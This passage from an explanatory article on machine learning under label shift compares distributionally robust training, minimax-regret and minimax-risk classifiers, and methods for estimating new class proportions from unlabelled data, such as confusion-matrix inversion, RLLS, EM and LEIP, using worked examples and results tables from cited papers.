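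According to an appendix to the paper, the worst case in a ball of fixed radius does not have the exponential form. This claim is based on a numerical solution for three equally common classes with losses of 1, 2 and 4 and a radius of 0.01. That solution has an expected loss of 2.507, but exponential weights reach 2.511 at the same radius, so the solver stopped short of the maximum.

### The original experiments

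Zhang and colleagues tested AdvShift on ImageNet with ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. The network's average error was about 24%, but its error on some classes was about 80%. The three hardest classes (cassette player, maillot and water jug) were equally common in the training data, so rarity was not the reason. After training, the researchers measured each network's error on each class and computed its overall error under the worst class proportions within a given divergence.

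For large divergences, AdvShift lowered this worst-case error by about 8 percentage points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on the validation images. AdvShift still did better than balanced training and an earlier algorithm that minimises the loss on the worst class. Networks trained from the start on fixed worst-case proportions also did worse than AdvShift, especially on the easy classes.

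The best radius was 0.1. Larger radii made training unstable, although the tests included much larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the radius used in training did not match the robustness the network reached, even on the training images. The radius was in effect a tuning parameter, and a user could find out how large a shift the network withstood only by auditing it after training.

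On CIFAR-100, AdvShift again beat ordinary training by a clear margin, and the worst-class algorithm matched AdvShift when the radius was large. The network in this test was too small to fit its training data perfectly.

### Later tests and corrections after training

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, tested AdvShift against their own method, DROPS, which leaves the network unchanged and only rescales its output probabilities. DROPS uses the exponential formula to compute class weights from errors on held-out data, corrects the outputs as if those weights were the target proportions, and repeats. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a suitable loss, the best classifier for a ball around equal proportions has the same form, with the correct probabilities adjusted to some set of proportions in the ball.

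They made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 unbalanced, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. The table shows the average accuracy across classes and the lowest accuracy over all class proportions in a KL ball of radius 1 around equal ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst in ball | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, worst in ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3% | 43.3% | 38.0% | 6.5% |
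| AdvShift | 69.4% | 48.2% | 38.4% | 10.7% |
| Outputs corrected for equal proportions | 77.9% | 64.5% | 43.7% | 14.3% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 75.5% | 43.2% | 25.6% |

AdvShift improved on ordinary training, but a simple correction for equal class proportions, without an adversary, improved on it by much more. The test did not suit AdvShift because Wei and colleagues measured shifts around equal proportions, and AdvShift protects against shifts around the training proportions.

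DROPS also had an advantage because it learned its weights from a balanced held-out set with about 500 images of each CIFAR-10 class, while the training set had at most 50 images of the rarest class. A developer with 500 images of that class would probably train on most of them. Still, the simple correction produced a large enough gain that output corrections seem worth trying before adversarial training.

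### Why robust training can stop helping

An adversary that chooses class proportions can only change the weights on the class losses. Once a network has zero training loss on every class, its worst-case training loss over the ball equals its average training loss, however badly it does on new examples of the hard classes.

In theory, the path a method takes to zero loss often does not affect the final model. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that keep changing the weights on training examples, including most forms of distributionally robust optimisation. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Its simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Whatever the weights, each update adds a combination of the training inputs to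 the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every example, so every method that fits the data ends at the same model.

Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights and training with an adversary that updated those weights all converged to the same parameters. They also extend the proof to very wide neural networks, provided the example weights converge to positive values. Penalizing large parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

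This is the same problem that Byrd and Lipton found with fixed class weights, and it may be why AdvShift's gains on ImageNet were so much smaller on new images. But the theorems describe networks of nearly unlimited width trained for unlimited time, so they do not rule out gains for a network whose training stops early or that cannot fit all its data. Methods such as DROPS avoid the problem because they use errors on held-out data, which do not fall to zero when the network memorises its training set.

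### Choosing the radius

The radius of a divergence ball is harder to justify to an expert than an interval for a class proportion. A doctor can judge whether more than 30% of next winter's patients could have a disease, and a survey can show if that judgment is wrong, but few doctors could judge whether the KL divergence could exceed 0.26.

The same radius also covers very different shifts. With 1,000 equally common classes, the ball that lets one class grow from 0.1% to 4% also lets half the classes grow by 46% while the other half shrink by 46%. An expert may consider one shift likely and the other impossible, but a single radius cannot allow one and exclude the other.

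One remedy is to derive the radius from a shift that the expert understands. If class C could grow to 25% while the others shrink in proportion, the radius has to be at least 0.09. A user can also start from the highest acceptable error. If that is 0.15, the largest safe radius for the example classifier is again about 0.09, and the worst population in the ball is 47% A, 28% B and 25% C. The expert then judges whether a worse population could occur.

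The user can also set the radius from past populations by computing the divergence of each one from the training proportions and taking the largest, perhaps with a margin. The resulting ball covers shifts up to that size in every direction, including many that have never occurred. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) states that the general approach of bounding the target risk by the worst case over a divergence ball is conservative.

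According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), distributionally robust optimisation has the advantage when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not. The paper finds that robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is very uncertain. This method sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can exceed it as the shift grows.

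A user who can list plausible populations may not need a radius. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) criticise divergence balls because the radius comes from outside the problem and the worst cases are often hard to interpret. For a broader kind of shift than label shift, they build the uncertainty set from specific scenarios and all mixtures of them.

The same idea works for class proportions. Suppose the shares of A, B and C were 55%, 30% and 15% one winter and 50%, 25% and 25% another. The example classifier's error is 0.118 in the first winter and 0.150 in the second. Because risk is linear in the proportions, no mixture of the two can have an error above 0.150. An expert can discuss each winter separately, but the guarantee does not cover a winter with a higher error than those listed.

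## Minimising regret instead of risk

Caps, ratios and divergence balls change which populations a guarantee covers, but the goal is still to minimise worst-case risk, and doing so sometimes gives an absurd answer.

Suppose an insurance company has to decide which customers to send a brochure to. A brochure costs 1 if the customer doesn't buy and brings a profit of 17 if the customer does. Customers who get no brochure cost nothing and buy nothing. If the company doesn't know the share of buyers, the worst case is that there are none and every brochure loses money. The minimax classifier therefore sends no brochures. In the dataset used with these costs, 6% of customers were buyers, so even sending one to everyone would have earned 0.08 per customer.

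Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, use direct marketing to argue that minimax can be too conservative, because it may plan for a market with no buyers. They propose judging a classifier by its regret, the gap between its risk and V. The minimax regret classifier has the lowest maximum regret over the uncertainty set U:

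argmin over δ of max over π in U of [ R(π, δ) − V(π) ]

The criterion goes back to Savage (1951). Mailing nobody has a regret of 17 per customer if everyone would have bought, while mailing everyone has a regret of 1 if nobody would have bought. A company that minimises its maximum regret will therefore send a lot of brochures.

### Regret is highest at a corner of the uncertainty set

The risk of a fixed classifier is linear in the class proportions and V is concave. Regret is a linear function minus a concave one, so it is convex. Write r(π) for the regret of a fixed classifier. If π is a mixture of proportions a and b, with weights λ and 1−λ, then

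r(π) ≤ λ r(a) + (1−λ) r(b)

The regret at a mixture of a and b is therefore at most the larger of the regrets at a and b. When U is defined by bounds on the proportions, every point in it is a mixture of its corners, so the maximum regret occurs at a corner. (The 2007 paper swaps the words "convex" and "concave" here, but its conclusion is correct.) A divergence ball has a curved surface instead of corners, and the maximum lies on that surface.

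With two classes, the user only has to check regret at the two ends of an interval, but auditing regret takes more work than auditing risk when there are more classes. The greedy procedure finds the worst-case risk without computing V, the best achievable risk. To find the worst-case regret, the user has to compute V at every corner of the uncertainty set, because it differs from corner to corner. If ten classes each make up 10% of the training data and can each move by up to 5 percentage points, the set has 252 corners.

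### When both criteria choose the same classifier

If the proportions are completely unknown, each corner is a population that consists of a single class. The best rule there gives everyone that class's label and pays only the cost of a correct decision, c_k. The maximum regret is therefore

max_k (R_k − c_k)

Under 0-1 loss, correct decisions have zero loss, so the worst-case regret is the largest class-conditional risk, which is also the worst-case risk. A classifier that minimises one therefore minimises the other. This implication also holds whenever correct decisions have the same loss in every class, even if some errors have larger losses than others.

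In the running example, the threshold of 1 therefore minimises both the worst-case risk and the maximum regret over all proportions, which both equal 0.159. Minimising regret would not have prevented the minimax classifier's large loss of average accuracy on the skin-lesion photographs. A population containing only the hardest class has a Bayes risk of zero, so its regret equals its risk, with nothing subtracted for the difficulty of that class.

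In the insurance example, the two criteria differ because a correct decision costs 0 for a non-buyer and −17 for a buyer. That difference depends on how the company records outcomes. If it records a missed sale as a loss of 17 and a completed sale as 0, correct decisions cost the same in both classes, and minimax risk also favours sending many brochures. Regret is the same either way, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a class changes R and V equally.

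### Positives between 5% and 30%

When class proportions are bounded, minimising worst-case regret is not equivalent to minimising worst-case risk, even under 0-1 loss, because the Bayes risk V usually differs between the corners of the allowed range. Suppose that positives make up between 5% and 30% of the target population. V is 0.040 at 5% and 0.139 at 30%.

| Classifier | Threshold | Error at 5% | Error at 30% | Regret at 5% | Regret at 30% |
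|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training classifier | 2.10 | 0.044 | 0.174 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Minimax regret within bounds | 1.82 | 0.054 | 0.153 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Minimax risk within bounds | 1.42 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Unrestricted minimax | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.020 |

The minimax-risk rule is the Bayes classifier for 30% positives, so it has regret only when the share is smaller. Raising the threshold to 1.82 gives the minimax-regret rule, which has equal regret at both ends of the range. This change cuts the maximum regret from 0.047 to 0.014 but raises the worst-case error from 0.139 to 0.153. If the share stays at 10%, the minimax-regret rule makes 74 mistakes per 1,000 people, compared with 98 for the minimax-risk rule and 70 for the training classifier.

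The slope of the chord between the points on V at 5% and 30% positives determines this threshold. A classifier has equal regret at both ends if its risk line is parallel to this chord, and it is a Bayes classifier if its risk line is tangent to V. The tangent parallel to the chord touches V at about 16% positives, and the Bayes classifier for that share has a threshold of 1.82.

No other classifier has a lower maximum regret. A share of 16% is a weighted average of 5% and 30%. If we average any classifier's regrets at 5% and 30% with the same weights, we get its risk at 16% minus the height of the chord there. That risk is at least V, which is 0.014 above the chord at 16%. The average regret is therefore at least 0.014, and so is the larger of the two regrets.

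The lower bound matters more for regret than for risk. If the expert lowers it from 5% to 1%, the minimax-risk threshold stays at 1.42, but the regret threshold rises to 1.93 and the maximum regret rises to 0.022. The worst-case error at the regret threshold is then 0.160, slightly above the 0.159 that a user can guarantee without any bounds.

A bound on the class proportions that doesn't lower the worst-case risk can still lower the maximum regret. If the share of positives is known to be between 40% and 60%, the best threshold is still 1 under both criteria, but the maximum regret falls from 0.159 to 0.005. The guaranteed error stays the same, but the user now knows that learning the exact share would reduce the error by at most half a percentage point.

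As with risk, minimising regret for each patient separately gives a different rule. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) distinguishes the two versions and notes that researchers often use the patient-by-patient one because it is easier to solve. In the running example, the patient-by-patient rule has a threshold of 1.95, the same as when worst-case risk is minimised patient by patient, and its maximum regret is 0.023 instead of 0.014.

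### Training a network for minimax regret

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues train a neural network while searching for the proportions π that are least favourable in terms of regret. They start from the training proportions and repeat three steps:

1. Train the network for one pass through the data, scaling each update by the importance weight of the example's class under π.
2. Use the network's errors on the training data to estimate each class's regret, r_k = R_k − c_k, and the average regret r̄ = Σ_k π_k r_k.
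3. Multiply each π_k by exp(ρ π_k (r_k − r̄)) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The number ρ sets the speed of the search.

The procedure increases the weight of classes with above-average regret until the regrets are roughly equal. When the class proportions are bounded, it adds a penalty that pushes a proportion back as it approaches its bound. In this case it also replaces the costs c_k with estimates of the Bayes risk at the corners of the uncertainty set, and measures regret from the plane through those estimates.

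This works if the user gives only a lower bound for each class, because with K classes the set of allowed proportions then has K corners, and one plane passes through all of them. If the user also gives upper bounds, the set can have more corners than one plane can fit, and the user would have to treat each corner separately.

The search also assumes that V is smooth at the least favourable proportions. The paper gives an example where it isn't, because the classifier can use only one threshold and two are equally good. Choosing between them at random for each case equalises the regret. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues did not pursue this, because they thought the situation was uncommon and a more flexible classifier would be a better remedy.

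The procedure relies on class weights and training errors, so it could fail with a large network that fits its training data perfectly. The paper outlines an alternative that leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs for the current π in each round, but does not test it.

### What the 2007 experiments found

The first test used 4,000 artificial cases drawn from two overlapping bell curves, with 7% positives. The loss was 2 for a correctly classified negative, 0 for a correctly classified positive, 4 for a false alarm and 5 for a missed positive. With no bounds on the proportion of positives, the maximum regret was 3.39 for the standard network, which assumed the training proportions, and 0.77 for the minimax regret network. The researchers then restricted the proportion to between 5% and 45% and trained another network for those bounds. They repeated this comparison on eight real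 datasets. The table shows the maximum regret within the bounds for the artificial data and six of the real datasets.

| Dataset | Standard | Minimax regret, no bounds | Minimax regret, with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Insurance Company | 2.33 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Page-blocks | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| German Credits | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Munich Credits | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
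| Australian Credits | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Pen-digits | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Each dataset has its own costs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On the artificial data, the lowest possible maximum regret was 0.19, so the trained network came fairly close. For the real datasets, nobody knows the true Bayes risk at the corners. If the estimates of it were too high, the regrets in the table are too low.

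The unrestricted regret rule did worse than the standard network on two of the credit datasets. For Australian Credits, a good loan earned 1, a bad loan lost 5 and a refusal cost nothing. The standard network's results suggest that it refused almost everyone, which is close to optimal when between 25% and 80% of applicants are bad risks, the range allowed in the experiment. The unrestricted regret rule also covers a population in which everyone repays. Its class regrets imply that it accepted 24% of good applicants and 17% of bad ones. With 80% bad risks, that loses 0.64 per applicant, while refusing everyone loses nothing. Minimising regret can therefore protect against populations that will not occur, so realistic bounds matter as much as they do when minimising risk.

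The Insurance Company results show the same weakness. Without bounds, the minimax-risk network had a maximum regret of 16.32, close to the 17 for mailing nobody. The regret network reduced this to 0.92 by mailing about 87% of non-buyers and missing about 5% of buyers. But mailing everyone, which needs no classifier, has a maximum regret of 1, so the regret network was hardly better.

Lower regret came with a higher worst-case risk when correct decisions had unequal losses. On Page-blocks, a five-class dataset, the minimax-risk network had a worst-case risk of 0.10 and a maximum regret of 0.86, while the minimax-regret network had 0.20 for both. On Pen-digits, where every correct decision had a loss of 0, both networks had a worst-case risk and a maximum regret of 0.029, as the theory predicts. Balancing the training data raised the maximum regret on three of the eight real datasets, so it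 was not a reliable substitute for minimax-regret training.

The experiments did not compare the bounded regret rule with a minimax-risk rule for the same bounds, although a user with an expert's bounds would have to choose between the two rules.

### Choosing between risk and regret

Minimising worst-case risk suits a user who has a fixed tolerance for harm. Suppose a regulator lets a clinic use the test in the running example only if at most 15% of results are wrong. When between 5% and 30% of patients are positive, the minimax-risk rule meets this limit, but the regret rule's error reaches 15.3%. Wrong results harm patients just as much even if a perfectly informed clinic would also have made many mistakes.

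Regret is more suitable when a competitor may know the proportions. If a rival laboratory has surveyed the population, the regret rule will make at most 14 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the rival's best classifier, whereas the risk rule could make 47 more. Regret also suits a manager whose superiors will later compare the results with what was achievable. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a treatment rule with small maximum regret as near-optimal in every possible state of the world.

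A user who cares about both risk and regret can set a limit on risk and minimise regret within it. A threshold of 1.77 just meets the clinic's 15% limit and has a maximum regret of 0.016, almost as low as the regret rule's 0.014.

Much of the case for minimising regret comes from situations where the risk is high whichever model is chosen. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a model must predict a quantity with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and is scored by squared error. In one population the quantity is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

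Predicting 0.3 gives a risk of 0.29 in the coin population and 0.04 in the other, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.26 and 0.25. Minimising the worst-case risk selects 0.6, while minimising regret selects 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the risk by 0.03 in the coin population, where most of the error is unavoidable, and raises it by 0.21 in the other.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make a similar point about infrastructure planning, where a single disaster scenario can determine the whole plan even though the choice of plan hardly affects the disaster. They also simulated random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, and the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax cost. The advantage is modest, and random costs may not resemble those of real classifiers.

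Regret is usually computationally harder to minimise than risk, because the best achievable risk in each population is unknown. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, handle this by training one extra model for each population alongside the main one. This is feasible for a few hospitals, but label shift with many classes could require hundreds of models, one for each corner.

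A false upper bound can also harm the regret rule more than the minimax-risk rule. In the running example, if 90% of people are positive, the regret rule's error is 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the minimax-risk rule designed for the same bounds. Minimising worst-case risk is therefore safer when the bounds are doubtful and large errors are unacceptable.

### The objection from irrelevant alternatives

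The best-known objection to regret comes from decision theory. Regret depends on the best available option, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows how. Their three models, here called F, G and H, have the following risks in two populations. (The original gives H a risk slightly above 0.50 in the first, here taken as 0.51.)

| Model | Risk in population 1 | Risk in population 2 | Maximum regret | Maximum regret without F |
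|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | not available |
| G | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A hospital that minimises regret buys H if it can choose only between G and H. If F is also on offer, it switches to G. Agarwal and Zhang consider H arguably the right choice, since it does almost as well as G in the first population and much better in the second. A hospital that minimises the worst-case risk buys H whether or not F is available.

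Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit this when a planner chooses between their projects. The company that sells G could offer F just to make H look worse. Pairwise comparisons by maximum regret can also form a cycle, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

Defenders of regret reply that such alternatives are relevant. With F available, a risk of zero is achievable in the first population, which matters to someone who will be compared with the best achievable result. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, gives conditions that together imply minimax regret. One of these conditions, as Anderson and Zachary explain, is a weaker form of independence, under which a new option cannot change the choice between the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option does at least as well. A vendor therefore can't influence the hospital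 with a product that is never the best. Anderson and Zachary also point out that any rule that doesn't imply probabilities for the scenarios, including minimax risk, will break some plausible axiom of rational choice.

The objection is weaker for a classifier with fixed inputs if the user measures regret from the true Bayes risk, because another vendor's network that uses the same inputs cannot change V. But in practice users estimate V from the models they have trained, so a new model that does unusually well at one corner can change which classifier they choose.

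A new measurement does lower V. If a better blood test comes on the market, the clinic has to decide whether to compare itself with laboratories that use it. Halpern and Leung (2016) raise a related difficulty in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. When decisions are made over time, it is not clear whether opportunities already passed up should still count. If the clinic declined to buy the better test last year, its regret this year depends on whether the comparison still includes that test.

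## Estimating the new class proportions from unlabelled data

Every rule so far takes the user's knowledge of the class proportions as given, whether that is an exact figure, a range or nothing at all. But a deployed classifier also receives unlabelled cases from the target population, and these contain information about the proportions. Under label shift, each class produces the same distribution of inputs as before, so a change in the overall distribution of inputs shows how the class proportions have changed.

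### Why counting predictions gives the wrong answer

The share of cases the classifier flags is a simple but usually wrong estimate of the share of positives. In the running example, if 30% of the target population is positive, the training rule flags 138 of the 300 positives and 13 of the 700 negatives among 1,000 people. This gives an estimate of 15%, half the true share. If 1% of people are positive, the same rule flags 2.2%, more than twice the true share. Missed positives and false positives cancel only when about 3.2% of people are positive. The estimate is wrong even without a shift, since the rule flags 6% of the training population, where 10% are positive.

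Lipton and colleagues raise this problem in their example of a pneumonia clinic, where the share of flagged patients rises from 0.1% to 5% in January. They suspect that the true share is above 5%, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will underestimate the probability of pneumonia in doubtful cases. Under label shift, the classifier's false-alarm rate stays the same in January. If it flagged 0.1% of patients when 0.1% had pneumonia, that rate is at most about 0.1%, so nearly all the patients it flags in January are ill. If it also detects only half of the ill patients, about 10% of January's patients have pneumonia, which would support their suspicion.

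### Inverting the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records how often each true class receives each predicted label. Let C_lk be the share of class-k cases that the classifier labels l, and let q_l be the share of target cases that it labels l. Under label shift C_lk is the same in both populations, so the law of total probability gives

q_l = Σ_k C_lk π′_k

The user can measure q by running the classifier on unlabelled target cases, and C from labelled cases of the old population that the classifier did not train on. This leaves one linear equation per class, with the target proportions π′_k as the only unknowns. In matrix form q = Cπ′, so π′ = C⁻¹q. Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, because it uses nothing but the classifier's outputs. With two classes it reduces to

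share of positives = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, this gives (0.15 − 0.018)/(0.461 − 0.018), or about 30%. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned of a 1966 version of this method from epidemiology, where it is used to correct the results of screening tests.

The method can work with a biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated classifier, but it requires three conditions. One is that the confusion matrix C is invertible, meaning no class's pattern of predicted labels is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns. With two classes, this only requires the detection rate to differ from the false-alarm rate. If a classifier treats mild and severe cases identically, the data determine only their combined share. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or averaging the predicted probabilities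 instead of counting labels. These averages can differ between classes even if the classifier never predicts one of the labels.

Every class in the target population must also appear in the training data. If some patients had a new disease, the classifier would give them one of the old labels, and the equations would count them in the old classes. Finally, label shift must hold, because otherwise C is the wrong matrix for the target population. The formula produces an estimate even when these last two conditions fail.

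### How many unlabelled cases it takes

The standard error of an estimate is how far it typically is from the true value because of sampling. The table gives the standard error for a sample of 1,000 people from a population that is 30% positive, assuming the user knows exactly how the classifier behaves on each class.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Testing all 1,000 people with a perfect test | 1.4 |
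| Maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities | 2.0 |
| Inversion with average probabilities | 2.1 |
| Inversion with labels, threshold 2.10 | 2.6 |
| Inversion with labels, threshold 3.30 | 5.5 |

The classifier in the last row was trained on data with 1% positives and detects fewer than one positive in ten. Its detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate, so dividing by their difference magnifies the sampling noise.

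In practice, the confusion matrix is also an estimate. If the user measured the detection rate on only 100 labelled positives, that alone adds an error of about 3.4 points, which more unlabelled cases will not remove.

Inversion can also produce impossible values. When a class's true share is 1%, a sample of 1,000 people gives a negative estimate about 15% of the time. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes on that class.

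Their theorem on the estimation error depends on the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. Each cell of this matrix is a share of all training cases rather than of its class, and solving the equations gives the importance weights directly. In the running example the smallest singular value is 0.045, and the theorem applies only with more than about 520,000 labelled cases. The method can be useful with far fewer, since 100 labelled positives limit the error from the detection rate to about 3.4 points.

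Correcting the classifier does not require a very precise estimate. With only 100 unlabelled cases, the standard error is 8 percentage points when 30% of people are positive. A classifier corrected with such an estimate makes about 4 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the minimum possible, compared with 36 more for an uncorrected classifier. But if the share of positives is still 10%, the correction again adds about 4 mistakes, while the uncorrected classifier makes no more than the minimum. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest testing for a shift and correcting only when one has probably occurred.

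### Shrinking the estimate towards no shift

Another response to a noisy estimate is to use only part of it. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, write the importance weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ is zero when nothing has changed. Their method, known as RLLS, has two steps:

1. Choose the θ that minimises ‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖, where b is the change in the frequencies of the predicted labels and Δ reflects the uncertainty in C.
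2. Use the weights 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

In the first step, ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and the penalty discourages large shifts. Because neither length is squared, the estimate is the same as in plain inversion when Δ is below the smallest singular value of C. The penalty matters when C is so close to uninvertible that uncertainty in C could make the solution meaningless.

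In the running example, the second step with λ = 0.5 changes an estimate of 30% to 20%, halfway back to the training share of 10%. If the true share is 30%, assuming 20% adds 7 mistakes per 1,000 people.

To choose λ, the user sets an upper limit θ_max on the size of the shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues bound the extra error of the retrained classifier by a sum that includes (1−λ)θ_max for ignoring part of the shift and λ times the estimation error for trusting the estimate. This sum is linear in λ, so it always favours 0 or 1. Their rule, which leaves out logarithmic factors, uses the full estimate once the number of unlabelled cases reaches

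1 / (θ_max² (σ − 1/√n)²)

where n is the number of labelled cases and σ is the smallest singular value. With 10,000 labelled cases in the running example, a user who thinks the share could rise to 30% would trust the estimate after about 200 unlabelled cases. A user who thinks it could rise only to 15% would wait for about 3,200.

In Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' experiments, values of λ between 0 and 1 often did better than either extreme. They trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with five of the ten digits cut to 1% each, and tested on equal proportions. With very few unlabelled images, ignoring the estimate gave the highest accuracy. A partial correction was best with between 10 and 500 images, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000.

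The bound does not show this because it adds the two errors, whereas the risk that small errors actually add grows with their square. In the running example with 100 unlabelled cases, the best λ for squared error is about 0.4 if the true share is 15% and about 0.9 if it is 30%. But the user would have to know the size of the shift to calculate these values.

RLLS beat plain inversion in all of these 2019 tests, with the largest margins when shifts were large or samples were small. In some cases a classifier with no correction beat both. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion about real data, which usually do not satisfy label shift exactly.

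### Maximum likelihood, step by step

Inversion with labels treats a case the classifier is barely willing to flag the same as one it is sure about. Saerens and colleagues' 2002 method uses the probabilities instead. It looks for the proportions under which the unlabelled inputs would have been most likely, using an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start with a guess, usually the training proportions.
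2. Correct the probabilities of every target case as if the guess were right, with the formula for known proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target cases, and use the averages as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the running example with a very large sample, the guess rises from 10% to 18%, then 24%, then 27%, and each further round closes about half of the remaining gap to 30%. The first average is too low because the original probabilities are based on only 10% of people being positive. The corrected probabilities use a larger share, which raises the next average, and the process stops when the share used and the average are equal.

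The quantity that EM maximises is

Σ_i ln( Σ_k w_k p(k|x_i) )

where i runs over the target cases and w_k is the importance weight of class k. This function is concave in the weights, so the algorithm cannot get stuck on a local peak. A class that starts with a share of zero would stay at zero, however, because step 2 multiplies its probabilities by zero. Unlike plain inversion, EM never produces a negative share.

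### Why maximum likelihood needs calibration

EM assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. For the overconfident network from the discussion of known proportions, whose log-odds are twice as large as they should be, EM would estimate a share of about 19% when the true share is 30%. On the training population itself, where 10% of people are positive, it would estimate 6%. Collecting more unlabelled cases would not correct these errors. Inversion would still give 30% in the first case, because doubling the log-odds does not change which people the network flags.

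Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood finds the true proportions, given enough data, if the probabilities are canonically calibrated and the confusion matrix built from them is invertible. Their error bound has two parts. One part comes from the limited number of unlabelled cases and shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. The other is proportional to the calibration error and does not shrink as unlabelled cases are added. They also show that the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift in an example with two equally common classes and a single threshold.

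Developers can usually reduce miscalibration with labelled data from the old population. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, and a constant of 2 would fully correct the overconfident network. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a separate offset for each class. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset.

### How the two approaches are related

Garg and colleagues also show that a confusion matrix is a crude way to calibrate a classifier. In the training population of the running example, 74% of flagged people are positive, compared with about 6% of the others. Replacing each person's original probability with the percentage for their group gives calibrated probabilities. Maximum likelihood applied to these new probabilities gives the same answer as inverting the matrix, as long as the inversion produces no negative share.

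The crude version loses information. A person with a reading of 2.2 has a 55% chance of being positive and a person with a reading of 4.0 has a 98% chance, but the crude version assigns both of them 74%. This is why maximum likelihood has a smaller standard error in the table above (2.0 points) than inversion with labels (2.6 points).

Garg and colleagues tested this explanation in 2020 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data, drawing 100 datasets for each size of shift. With well-calibrated probabilities, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the other methods. With the crude probabilities, it did about as well as plain inversion. Its advantage therefore came from the finer probabilities rather than from maximising likelihood. Sorting cases into more groups by probability also lowered the error, at least when the probabilities were exact, but with limited labelled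 data, too many groups could make the calibration worse.

### Recent comparisons

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compare counting, RLLS and EM with a new method called LEIP. It works in three stages:

1. Take the cases that the classifier is most confident about, and count their predicted labels.
2. Go through the remaining cases from most to least confident. Correct each one's probabilities for the proportions counted so far, then add its most probable label to the count.
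3. Correct the probabilities of all cases for the final count, and count the labels once more.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with 50 random sets of target proportions for each strength of shift. In one example of a strong shift, a single class made up 44% of the target population and six of the ten classes made up less than 1% each. In one example of a mild shift, every class made up between 6% and 13%. The table shows the mean squared error of the importance weights on CIFAR-10, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for estimating the confusion matrix.

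| Shift | Calibration | Counting | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 50.1 | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Strong | Bias-corrected temperature | not tested | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Strong | Vector scaling | not tested | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Mild | None | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| Mild | Bias-corrected temperature | not tested | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Mild | Vector scaling | not tested | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.35 |

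Calibration matters as much as the choice of estimator. Under strong shift, calibrating with vector scaling cut EM's error by a factor of almost 16 but barely changed RLLS's. Without calibration, RLLS was clearly the best estimator. A user who cannot calibrate the classifier is therefore probably better off inverting the confusion matrix, as RLLS does.

Counting did surprisingly well under mild shift. With only 1,000 labelled images, its error was 1.41, compared with at least 2.12 for the other methods, whatever the calibration. When the classifier is accurate and the proportions have barely changed, the bias of counting is smaller than the noise that a correction adds.

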